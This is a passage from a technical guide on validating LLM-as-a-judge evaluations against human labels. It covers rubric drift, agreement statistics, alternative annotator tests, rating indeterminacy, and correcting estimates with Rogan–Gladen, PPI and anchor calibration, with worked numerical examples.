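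Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. Another could not decide whether a model should list "Nike" when the tweet contained only "#Nike". One participant twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

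Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers who change a marking scheme after reading more exams. The study shows that a rubric written before anyone has graded real outputs is likely to change. But a study of nine people in short sessions can't show that criteria never settle, and they may well settle for a stable product with a narrow task.

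Drift causes two problems for validation. Early labels follow an older standard than later ones, so someone has to regrade them. And if a team revises the rubric to fit a set of outputs, then measures agreement on the same outputs, the result will be too good. A team can deal with both by keeping its sets apart:

1. Draw a development set. People and the judge score it in batches, and the team revises the rubric and the judge's prompt after each batch.
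2. When a new batch leads to no further changes, freeze the rubric, the prompt, the judge model, the statistic and the pass mark.
3. Draw a test set that nobody has used, and have people score it blind.
4. If the result leads to another revision, treat the test set as development data and draw a new one.

*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, first compared its judge with human labels for 100 agent logs. Those labels had been available during the judge's development, so an expert labelled another 100 logs blind to test the judge on new data. The judge caught all 36 violations that the expert found in the new sample, but 14 of the 50 logs it flagged contained no violation.

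### How human disagreement limits the result

With one rating per output, a disagreement could be the judge's mistake or the rater's. Several independent ratings help to tell which. In ScopeBench's first sample, five people labelled each of 100 logs, and most of the judge's apparent mistakes were on logs that divided them. The judge matched the people on 67 of the 68 logs where they were unanimous. It reported violations in nine logs where the majority saw none, but in eight of those, one or two of the five people had seen a violation too.

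Noise lowers the correlation between human and judge scores just as it lowers the correlation between two dimensions. To get the expected observed correlation, the same attenuation formula multiplies the true correlation by √(human reliability × judge reliability). Suppose one person's scores have a reliability of .6 and the judge's have a reliability of .9. Even if the judge measured exactly the quality that people are trying to score, the observed correlation would average √(.6 × .9), or .73. An observed correlation of .60 would correspond to a true correlation of .60/.73, or about .82.

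Averaging several people's ratings raises the limit. If each person's ratings have reliability r, the average of k people's ratings has reliability kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

| People averaged | Human reliability | Highest expected correlation with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .60 | .73 |
| 2 | .75 | .82 |
| 3 | .82 | .86 |
| 5 | .88 | .89 |

A judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other, so the human agreement limit is not a true maximum. Two people with a reliability of .6 correlate with each other at .60, but a perfectly valid judge that is more consistent than they are would correlate with each of them at .73. A judge that matches the human figure is only about as useful as one more person, and one that exceeds it is not necessarily superhuman. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that some apparent wins over people disappeared once judges and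 people were compared against the same reference.

The formula assumes that human and judge errors are independent, and it requires a good estimate of human reliability. If human reliability could be anywhere from .4 to .8, the true correlation behind an observed .60 could be anywhere from 1.00 to .71. That range is too wide to support a claim that human noise explains a judge's poor result.

Sometimes the noise in human scores is too small to explain why a judge disagrees with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored the same 300 responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was .967. If a judge disagrees with those scores, the likely reasons are the judge, its prompt or a bias that all nine people share.

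### How many outputs

For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for percent agreement is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

Here p is the observed agreement and n the number of outputs.

| Outputs | Observed agreement | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | ±5.9 points | 84.1% to 95.9% |
| 400 | 90% | ±2.9 points | 87.1% to 92.9% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many outputs. If the pass mark is 85%, only the sample of 400 supports a pass.

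Each figure that a team reports separately has its own margin of error, which depends on the number of outputs behind that figure. A sample of 100 outputs from five systems has 20 per system, so a rate of 90% for one system has a margin of about 13 points. Similarly, if 5% of 400 replies contain a violation, the team has only 20 replies from which to estimate the share of violations that the judge catches.

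The formula also understates the margin when the judge's errors are correlated across related outputs. Suppose the 400 outputs are four answers to each of 100 prompts, and the judge's errors on answers to the same prompt correlate at .3. The effective sample size is then 400 / (1 + 3 × .3), or about 210, and the margin grows from 2.9 to 4.1 points.

Agreement between human labellers also needs a margin of error. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people labelled 30 responses each. Kappa was .71 between the judge and people and .76 between people, and the paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with one another. But the human figure comes from only 90 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly .14, and the true gap could easily be zero or large enough to matter.

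With a fixed budget, a team has to choose between more outputs and more ratings per output. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, for some kinds of binary comparison, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones if the budget is large enough. But if each output is scored only once, the team can't estimate human reliability. A reasonable compromise is to have three people score a random part of the sample and one person score the rest.

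### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, which a kappa or a correlation doesn't show. The test checks whether the judge resembles the other raters about as well as each person does. It needs at least three people and, in Calderon et al.'s experience, 50 to 100 outputs.

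1. Leave out one person. For each output, measure how well the judge's label matches those of the remaining people, and do the same for the person left out. For categories, the measure is the share of identical labels. For numbers, it is the typical distance between scores.
2. Compute two probabilities. ρ(judge) is the share of outputs on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person left out. ρ(person) is the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
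3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the money and effort that the judge saves. Calderon and colleagues use .20 when the people are experts, .15 for skilled annotators and .10 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether ρ(judge) > ρ(person) − ε. With d = ρ(person) − ρ(judge), n outputs, and s as the standard deviation of the difference across outputs, the statistic is t = (d − ε) / (s/√n). A sufficiently negative t is a win for the judge.
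5. Repeat this for each person and correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins.
6. Divide the number of wins by the number of people. The judge passes if this winning rate, ω, is at least .5.

Suppose three experts score 100 replies, and we test whether the judge or the first expert better matches the other two. The judge matches them better on 16 replies, the first expert does on 20, and they tie on 64. Ties count for both, so ρ(judge) is .80, ρ(expert) is .84, and the difference d is .04. The standard deviation of the per-reply differences is .60. With the expert allowance of .20, t is −2.66 and the p-value is about .005, so the judge wins even after the correction. With an allowance of .10, t is −1.00 and the p-value is .16, so the judge doesn't win.

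The judge did slightly worse than the expert in this example and still won. Passing therefore means that the judge isn't worse than people by more than ε. Basing ε on cost gives the largest allowance to tasks that need experts, where mistakes may do the most harm. A team could instead base ε on how large a loss its users could tolerate.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten data sets with 3 to 50 raters each. The tasks included judging emotional support for young people, rating summaries and describing images. Without examples in the prompt, six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and data set, and none passed on MT-Bench or the summaries in SummEval. Adding four scored examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval, but asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the results worse.

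A model can pass on a data set as a whole without passing on every dimension. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed for colour features but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. A team that needs both kinds of feature should test them separately.

The test can also favor a judge that barely distinguishes between outputs. Calderon and colleagues compare judges by their average ρ(judge), the probability that a judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen person. On SummEval, a small Mistral model had the highest value (.62) without examples, although its scores correlated with people's at only .12. GPT-4o had a correlation of .54 but a value of only .48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven mix of scores. If most summaries deserve a 5, a judge that nearly always gives a 5 will be close to people most of the time. Studies should therefore report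 a correlation and a histogram of the scores alongside the test.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the human raters were right. Careless raters who disagree at random make the test harder to pass, which is useful. But raters who share a mistake, such as rewarding confident but false answers, make it easier for a judge with the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the labels are categories, a judge that always predicts the majority's label would get a perfect score, so a judge can do very well without ever representing a minority view.

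### When raters score different outputs

Large projects rarely have the same people rate everything. In MSI-Bench's human study, 340 of 472 criteria had at least two independent labels, but the overlap is often much smaller. If two people happen to score the same 20 outputs and agree on 85% of them, the margin of error is plus or minus 16 points. That makes it almost meaningless to compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Planning the overlap in advance helps. Han and colleagues gave each of their 60 outputs to three of four raters. If the rotation was even, every rater scored 45 outputs and shared 30 of them with each of the other raters.

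Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the alternative annotator test for data in which different people rate different outputs. They write that the original test needs the same people on every output. Its formulas do tolerate gaps, and most of Calderon and colleagues' data sets had some, but each person needs enough outputs for a separate test. The new version doesn't use the raters' identities at all. It needs at least three human ratings per output:

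1. Draw a random sample of the outputs, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. For each output, pick three of its human ratings. Make a copy of this panel and replace one of the three ratings with the judge's.
3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with several raters, for the all-human panels and for the mixed ones.
4. Add the allowance to the mixed panels' alpha and subtract the human alpha.
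5. Repeat many times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

For the panel size on which they calibrated the test, the allowance is:

ε = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If people reach an alpha of .60, the mixed panels' alpha is allowed to be up to .04 lower. The judge is in two of the three pairs in a panel of three, so a loss of .04 means that the judge agrees with people about .06 less than they agree with one another. The allowance shrinks as human agreement rises, which seems easier to defend than an allowance that grows with the raters' pay.

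Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. Eleven of the data sets didn't meet the older tests' requirements. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set (35%) with a prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with the best of five prompting methods for each combination. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, since picking the best of five favours methods that did well by chance.

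The result depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passed on one data set could easily fail on another. Judges that passed with 300 outputs often passed with about 100 too. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below .2, because there is then little common judgement for a model to preserve. Because the test ignores who gave each rating, it can't show that one rater is much stricter than the rest, or that the judge fits one group of people but not another. They suggest running the test separately for each group when group differences matter.

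### When several ratings are reasonable

Both tests ask each person for one rating per output, but sometimes a careful person would accept more than one. For example, whether a brusque but correct reply passes for tone depends on how the rater interprets "polite". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from disagreement between people because a single rater can consider both ratings right.

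Forcing people to choose can make the worse judge look better. Suppose people and two judges label the tone of 100 replies:

| Replies | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clearly polite | Polite | Polite | Polite |
| 20 clearly rude | Rude | Rude | 10 rude, 10 polite |
| 20 brusque, either label reasonable | Polite | Rude | Polite |

Judge A agrees with people on 80 of 100 replies and judge B on 90. A team that chose by agreement would pick B, even though B accepts half of the rude replies and A never gives an unreasonable label. If people and judges could tick every label they found reasonable, A would match people on all 100 replies.

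Guerdan and colleagues recommend that format, which they call a response set. For each output, the team computes how often people ticked each label and how often the judge ticked it over repeated runs. If 80% of people tick "polite" and 50% tick "rude", the human values are 0.8 and 0.5, which needn't add up to 1 because a person can tick both. The team then chooses the judge whose values have the smallest average squared difference from the human values. A simpler solution is to add a "both are reasonable" option and tell raters exactly when to use it.

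Teams can still use existing forced-choice labels. If people answer in both formats for about 100 outputs, the team can use the pairs to estimate which options the other raters would have ticked. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, choosing judges this way worked almost as well as using full response sets. If only forced choices are available, they suggest comparing the judge's distribution of labels with the whole distribution of human labels instead of the majority label. Response sets take raters more effort, and the method covers scales with separate options, not continuous scores.

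They tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The models varied in how they resolved unclear cases. When a model had chosen "not fluent" for a summary, the probability that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from .10 to .53. In the most striking case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first as a judge of toxic comments and Mistral Small seventh when they were measured by forced choices. Mistral Small ranked first when they were measured by response sets, and Claude's decisions to allow or block comments were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

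The 30% is the largest effect Guerdan and colleagues highlight, and it depends on assumptions about human response sets. The data sets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed various probabilities that a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. When that probability was below about .2 to .3, selecting judges with the best forced-choice statistic worked nearly as well as using the new method. The experiments show that relying on forced choices can lead a team to pick the wrong judge, but the team has to collect some response sets to learn how much this matters for its own task.

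A study of Thai bar-exam essays shows what can happen when a rubric can be read in two ways. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges scored the same 15 answers from 0 to 10, using the same question, model answer and official grading regulation. On the ten answers to two of the questions, the examiners agreed well (alpha = .75), and so did a panel of three leading models.

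The examiners disagreed about the five answers to the remaining question, on when a company director's acts bind the company. Some candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case, and the regulation has no rule for grading that omission. Two examiners considered the reasoning good and gave these answers 6 to 8 points, while the third considered it unusable and gave 1 or 2. The examiners' alpha was −.34 on this question, which is worse than chance, and .36 over all 15 answers.

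The three leading models reached an agreement of .77 over the same 15 answers because they all scored like the majority of the examiners. This doesn't show that they grade better than the examiners. Of the 26 judges, 22 scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, three scored between the lenient and strict examiners, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to the strict one. No judge consistently matched the strict examiner's scores.

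The evidence for this pattern is narrow. The analysis of the 26 judges uses three contested answers to one question, and only one examiner held the minority view. That examiner might simply be strict on this point. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also deliberately gave the examiners no practice round in which to compare their standards, because it would have erased the differences they wanted to study. An exam board would want a practice round in order to remove those differences.

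Averaging the examiners' scores would make the problem worse. Scores of 7, 7 and 1.5 average about 5, so a judge that gave a 5 would look the most accurate, although no examiner thought the answer deserved a 5. The team should keep the individual scores and report the judge's agreement with each reading. Only the Bar Council can make the lasting fix, which is to specify in the rubric how many points a correct answer loses when it leaves out the deciding section.

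## Correcting conclusions for the judge's errors

A judge that passes validation still makes errors. A team can use the human labels from the validation study to work out how often the judge errs and in which direction, then adjust its final figures to allow for this. Correction works much better for averages, such as the share of replies that break a rule, than for individual scores.

### Pass/fail verdicts

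Suppose a judge checks 10,000 of the online shop's replies for safety violations and flags 500 of them, or 5%. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. The flags come from both groups:

share flagged = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

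If sensitivity is .90 and specificity is .96, the true rate is .01/.86, or about 1.2%. The 10,000 replies contain about 116 violations. The judge flagged about 105 of them, together with about 395 harmless replies.

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and show that the raw rate is biased in a predictable direction. The shop's judge overstates the rate of violations when the true rate is below 29% and understates it above that, so the difference between a safe system and a dangerous one looks smaller than it is.

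### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Nearly all the replies are harmless, so a small error in specificity matters a lot. If the specificity were .95 instead of .96, the corrected rate would be zero. If it were .97, the corrected rate would be 2.3%. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use includes this uncertainty:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

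Here f is the share flagged among n outputs, t is the corrected rate, and se and sp are sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled m₀ harmless outputs and m₁ violations. With 50 labelled violations, the shop's intervals are:

| Labelled harmless replies | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0% to 4.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% to 2.3% |
| Both error rates known exactly | 0.7% to 1.7% |

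Running the judge on more replies would hardly narrow the first interval, because almost all of its width comes from the 200 labels.

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/f − 1) × √[(1 − sp)/(1 − se)]

For the shop, the rule gives about 12 harmless replies for every violation. It assumes that the share flagged is close to the true rate, but here the share flagged is four times as high. Using the corrected rate in the variance formula gives a ratio of about 55 to 1. A team that labels extra flagged replies to find violations must weight the results, or it will overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

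Sometimes the judge isn't worth using. If people labelled 250 random replies themselves, they would find about three violations, which gives an interval of roughly 0.2% to 3.5%. That is narrower than the first interval in the table, which also needs 250 labels.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than people alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about .85, even in the most favourable case of a 50% true rate. If both are .95, the judge helps when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested against human votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

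### Prediction-powered inference for scores

Sensitivity and specificity describe pass/fail verdicts. For scores, a method called prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average directly:

estimate = judge's average on the outputs without human scores + average of (human score − judge's score) on the outputs with them

Suppose the judge's average accuracy score for 10,000 replies is 4.3. People score another 200 replies, chosen at random, and give them 0.6 points less than the judge does on average. The estimate is 3.7. If N outputs have only a judge's score and n have both scores, its variance is:

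variance = V(judge)/N + V(human − judge)/n

The second term usually dominates, so the gain depends on how closely the judge's scores track human scores. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, the judge's scores have one of 0.8, and the two correlate at .7. The margin of error is then 0.11 points, compared with 0.15 for the 200 human scores alone. If the correlation is .3, the margin grows to 0.16, and using the judge makes the estimate less precise than using the human scores alone.

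A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving a poor judge less weight:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on outputs without human scores − judge's average on outputs with them)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best value is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by ((1 + n/N) × V(judge)). With that value, the variance of the estimate is never higher than it would be using the human scores alone.

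Both versions also work for pass/fail verdicts coded as 1 and 0. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even ordinary PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They estimated win rates for three pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the human votes as labels. The 90% intervals were .27 to .30 wide with PPI++, .35 to .44 with ordinary PPI and .76 to .96 with Rogan–Gladen.

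PPI++ was clearly the best of the three methods, but the judges seem to have added nothing. Each estimate used 41 to 49 human votes, which alone would give an interval about .25 wide. The judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, predicted the votes only slightly to moderately better than chance.

### When the corrections fail

Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because, unlike PPI, it remains valid when violations are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the outputs under study. If half the replies in the shop's labelled sample are violations and the judge flags 47% of that sample, the average human-minus-judge difference is +3 points. Adding this to the 5% flagged in ordinary use gives a PPI estimate of 8%, although the true rate is 1.2%. PPI would be correct on average with a random sample, or one weighted to match ordinary use.

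The Rogan–Gladen correction depends on a different assumption, that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. A team comparing two systems might measure these rates on one system's outputs and use them for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can badly distort the comparison. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

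| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the result worse, giving a confidence interval that lies entirely on the side of the wrong model. This happened because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was only .09 for Gemma's answers, compared with .38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the numerator.

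PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated the winner's lead. The reason may be an unlucky sample of labelled questions, since PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is this weak.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them. A small difference does not by itself justify using the same error rates across systems. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that includes the judge's error rates in the estimation and can let them vary between groups of outputs.

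### How many human labels a judge can save

Even with unlimited judge scores, PPI++ can't make an estimate from n human labels more precise than one from n / (1 − r²) human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the human and judge scores. Each human label therefore counts for at most 1.3 labels when r is .5 and 5.3 when r is .9.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the factor cannot exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. The theorem has these assumptions:

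- The human labels and the judge's verdicts are both binary.
- The labelled outputs are a random sample from the same population as the others.
- The estimate is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, and it uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the outputs.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

Even a judge that agrees with the labels 95% of the time can meet the last assumption. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a judge that called every answer correct would reach that level of agreement, and the theorem covers any judge that does no better. Dorner and colleagues show that for such judges r² is at most .5, which gives the factor of two.

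A judge can come close to the limit. Suppose the model gets 95 of 100 questions right, and the judge flags all five wrong answers and five right ones. The judge agrees with the labels 95% of the time, r² is .47, and each label is worth up to 1.9 labels. The shop's safety judge agrees with people on 96% of replies, but 98.8% of the replies are harmless. Its r² is much lower, at .18, so 250 labels are worth at most about 305.

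In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it was always below two. Those models are old, but the theorem applies to any judge and model that meet its assumptions.

A judge can save more human labels when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit for PPI++, under which each human label is worth at most 2/ε labels, where ε is the judge's number of errors divided by the model's. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, each label could be worth up to four. Assuming that the judge's error rates carry over from earlier work could also save labels, but Fiedler's biology example shows how risky that is.

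### Modelling the judge and the systems together

The methods described so far correct one average at a time. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute propose a regression that estimates the judge's severity and the difference between systems together.

In one of their examples, a fictional researcher called Florence wants to choose between systems A and B. Each system answers the same 50 questions, and Florence and an LLM judge both score all 100 answers from 1 to 10. The regression places every score on a hidden continuous scale:

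position = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for Florence, and the system variable is +1 for A and −1 for B. The regression also estimates nine cut-points that divide the hidden scale into the ten possible scores, so the step from 5 to 6 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10. Because the regression is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

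The judge's severity relative to Florence is 2β₁, and A's lead over B is 2β₂. In the example, the first is negative, the second is positive, and neither range includes zero, so Florence can conclude that the judge is harsher than she is and that A is better than B. The data are simulated, so the example shows how the method works but not how real judges behave.

This version assumes that the judge is equally harsh to both systems. If Florence scored them the same but the judge scored A one unit higher, the regression would estimate A's lead at about half a unit. With 100 human scores and 10,000 judge scores, the estimate would be almost the full unit. Dubois and colleagues address this in a later example by adding a separate effect for each combination of grader and system. The team can then base its conclusion on how the human graders compare A and B.

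The regression can also explain low agreement. In another simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha between the graders was below zero. Removing each grader's average severity made alpha much higher, so most of the disagreement came from differences in severity.

### Correcting individual scores

A team can calibrate individual scores with an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs that people have scored. Sunkavalli tested three methods on the Brazilian essays, which are scored out of 1000. An offset adds the average human-minus-judge difference to every judge score. Linear equating can also stretch or compress the scale. Equipercentile equating replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile.

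The table gives results for 400 essays outside the anchor set, averaged over 200 random splits. The errors are also averaged over all the judges. The last two columns show the share of all essays that Amazon Nova Lite, a particularly severe judge, put on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark.

| Calibration with 100 anchors | Typical error (points) | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
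| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Most of the benefit came from the first few anchors. The offset method reduced the error to 167 points with 10 anchors and 162 with 30. The difference between the offset and linear methods is too small to show which is better. Equipercentile equating did worse because it overfitted the 100 anchors.

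An error of 160 points is still very large. Giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores. Calibration removes a judge's average severity but can't change its ranking of the essays, and the judges' scores had correlations of only about .5 with the human scores. With that correlation, even the best linear correction leaves an error of about 154 points.

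For the same reason, Nova Lite still misclassified 26% of the essays after offset calibration. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted. Some of the 26% may be errors in the human scores. On one set of English essays with two trained raters, the first rater failed only 4% of the essays that the second had passed, but Sunkavalli tested the judges on that set only without calibration.

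An anchor set works only for the task it comes from. When Sunkavalli had judges give the same Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate scores, the judges' severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

### Detecting a new version of the judge

Anchors can also reveal that the judge has changed. The team scores the same anchors with the old and new versions and applies a paired t-test to the differences:

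t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of anchors)

With 20 anchors, each scored three times by each version, this test detected four of Sunkavalli's five version changes with a probability of at least .86. False alarms occurred 4% to 6% of the time. The smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100 anchors. For an 80% chance of detection, a team needs roughly:

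number of anchors = 8 × (standard deviation of the differences / smallest shift that matters)²

If the differences have a standard deviation of 100 points and a shift of 50 points would matter, the team needs about 32 anchors.

Tracking the judge's agreement with people instead is less efficient. With 20 anchors, a test based on weighted kappa had a .77 probability of detecting the 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The kappa test also wouldn't show whether the new version was harsher or more lenient. But the t-test compares only averages, so it could miss a change that mainly widens the spread of the scores, like the one from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Plotting the differences against the old scores would help reveal such a change.

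Correcting a shift requires human scores, even though detecting one doesn't. When Sunkavalli calibrated Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately, with 100 human-scored essays each, the apparent 133-point drop shrank to 0.1 points on average. In any single use, the remaining error would usually be within 13 points. The team should save the old version's scores for the anchors early, because a provider may withdraw a model without much warning. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

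## How validation is done in published and deployed evaluations

Published evaluations differ widely in how they check their judges. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents tasks that set two values against each other, and a judge scored the record of each agent's actions from 0 to 2 on a list of rubric items. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, which asks models to forecast real events. The forecasts are scored against actual outcomes, so only the models' written reasoning needs a judge. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) used a judge to score how cautiously four models treated a correlation that might not be causal.

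In 2025, OpenAI released two benchmarks that use LLM judges. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote, and PaperBench grades AI agents' attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers.

| Evaluation | Human labels used to test the judge | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-ValueBench | Three psychologists, 100 agent runs | 91.8% of rubric items |
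| Prophet Arena | Human ratings for 170 events | Over 94% of ratings within one point |
| Okumura | The author alone, 50 answers | 90.0%, κ = .786 |
| HealthBench | Physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria | Macro F1 of .71 |
| PaperBench | Graded attempts at five papers | F1 of .83 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items the judge passed that people also passed) and recall (the share of items people passed that the judge also passed). Macro F1 averages the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common verdict.

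### What the agreement figures leave out

Prophet Arena's measure is the most lenient of the five. Suppose people score 100 outputs on a five-point scale, giving 30 of them a 3, 40 a 4 and 30 a 5. Judge A gives every output a 4 without reading them. Judge B gives the same scores as people on 90 outputs but gives a 3 to the other ten, which people scored 5.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Within one point | 100% | 90% |
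| Exact agreement | 40% | 90% |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0 | .67 |

Judge A can never be off by more than one point, so it beats judge B on the first measure even though its scores contain no information. Whether Prophet Arena's 94% is good evidence therefore depends on how much the human ratings varied. If people had used all five scores equally often, a judge that always gave a 3 would have been within one point only 60% of the time, and 94% would be good evidence.

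Exact agreement is stricter, but it isn't corrected for chance. If the psychologists and the judge in Agent-ValueBench each gave 70% of the rubric items a 2, 20% a 1 and 10% a 0, their 91.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of .82. If they each gave 90% of the items a 2 and split the rest evenly between 1 and 0, kappa would be only .56.

Agent-ValueBench's judge erred mostly by scoring agents too high, which matters because the models' scores are very close together. On one set of moral values, the averages of 14 models ranged only from 5.94 to 6.27, apparently out of 10. If the judge scored 8.2% of the items one level too high, the average would rise by 0.41 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest models. The ranking would stay the same if every model gained equally, but it could change if the judge overscored some models more than others.

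Dong and colleagues conclude that agents built on different models have similar values. A judge that credits agents for behaviour they didn't show could contribute to that result by narrowing the gaps between their scores. Comparing the spread of the judge's scores with that of the psychologists' scores would test this. The benchmark also measures which of two conflicting values an agent favours. That measure is less vulnerable to this error because equal extra credit for both values cancels out.

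For HealthBench, OpenAI scored individual physicians in the same way as the judge, GPT-4.1, which gives a better basis for comparison than a raw percentage. The judge did better than the average physician on five of seven themes and better than at least a third of the physicians on every theme. Its macro F1 of .71 was close to the limit set by human agreement on these criteria, although it looks low without that context.

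### Whether the sample supports the claim

Okumura's main result comes from comparing two kinds of prompt that contained the same statistics about the use of AI in companies. One kind asked for an academic analysis and the other for management advice. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 480 answers from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific alternative explanation such as reverse causation. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of answers to academic prompts were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of answers to advice prompts.

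To validate the judge, Okumura scored 50 answers without seeing its scores. Claude Opus 4.7, which was also the judge, wrote all 50 in response to advice prompts. No person checked the judge's scores for the academic answers, which are half of the comparison, or for the other three models. Okumura had also written the rubric and predicted low scores for advice prompts. Since all 50 answers were to advice prompts, this prediction could have biased Okumura's scores even though the judge's were hidden.

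The human and judge scores never differed by more than one point, but the difference between a 1 and a 2 determines whether an answer counts as cautious.

The main result probably holds despite these weaknesses because the effect is so large. Even if correcting the judge's errors lowered every model's academic rate by 10 percentage points and raised its advice rate by 10, the gap would still exceed 60 points for each model. Smaller differences are less certain. After a follow-up prompt to reconsider the causal relationships, 71% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's incautious answers became cautious, compared with 92% to 100% for the other models. That difference might be partly due to how an Anthropic judge scores a Google model's answers.

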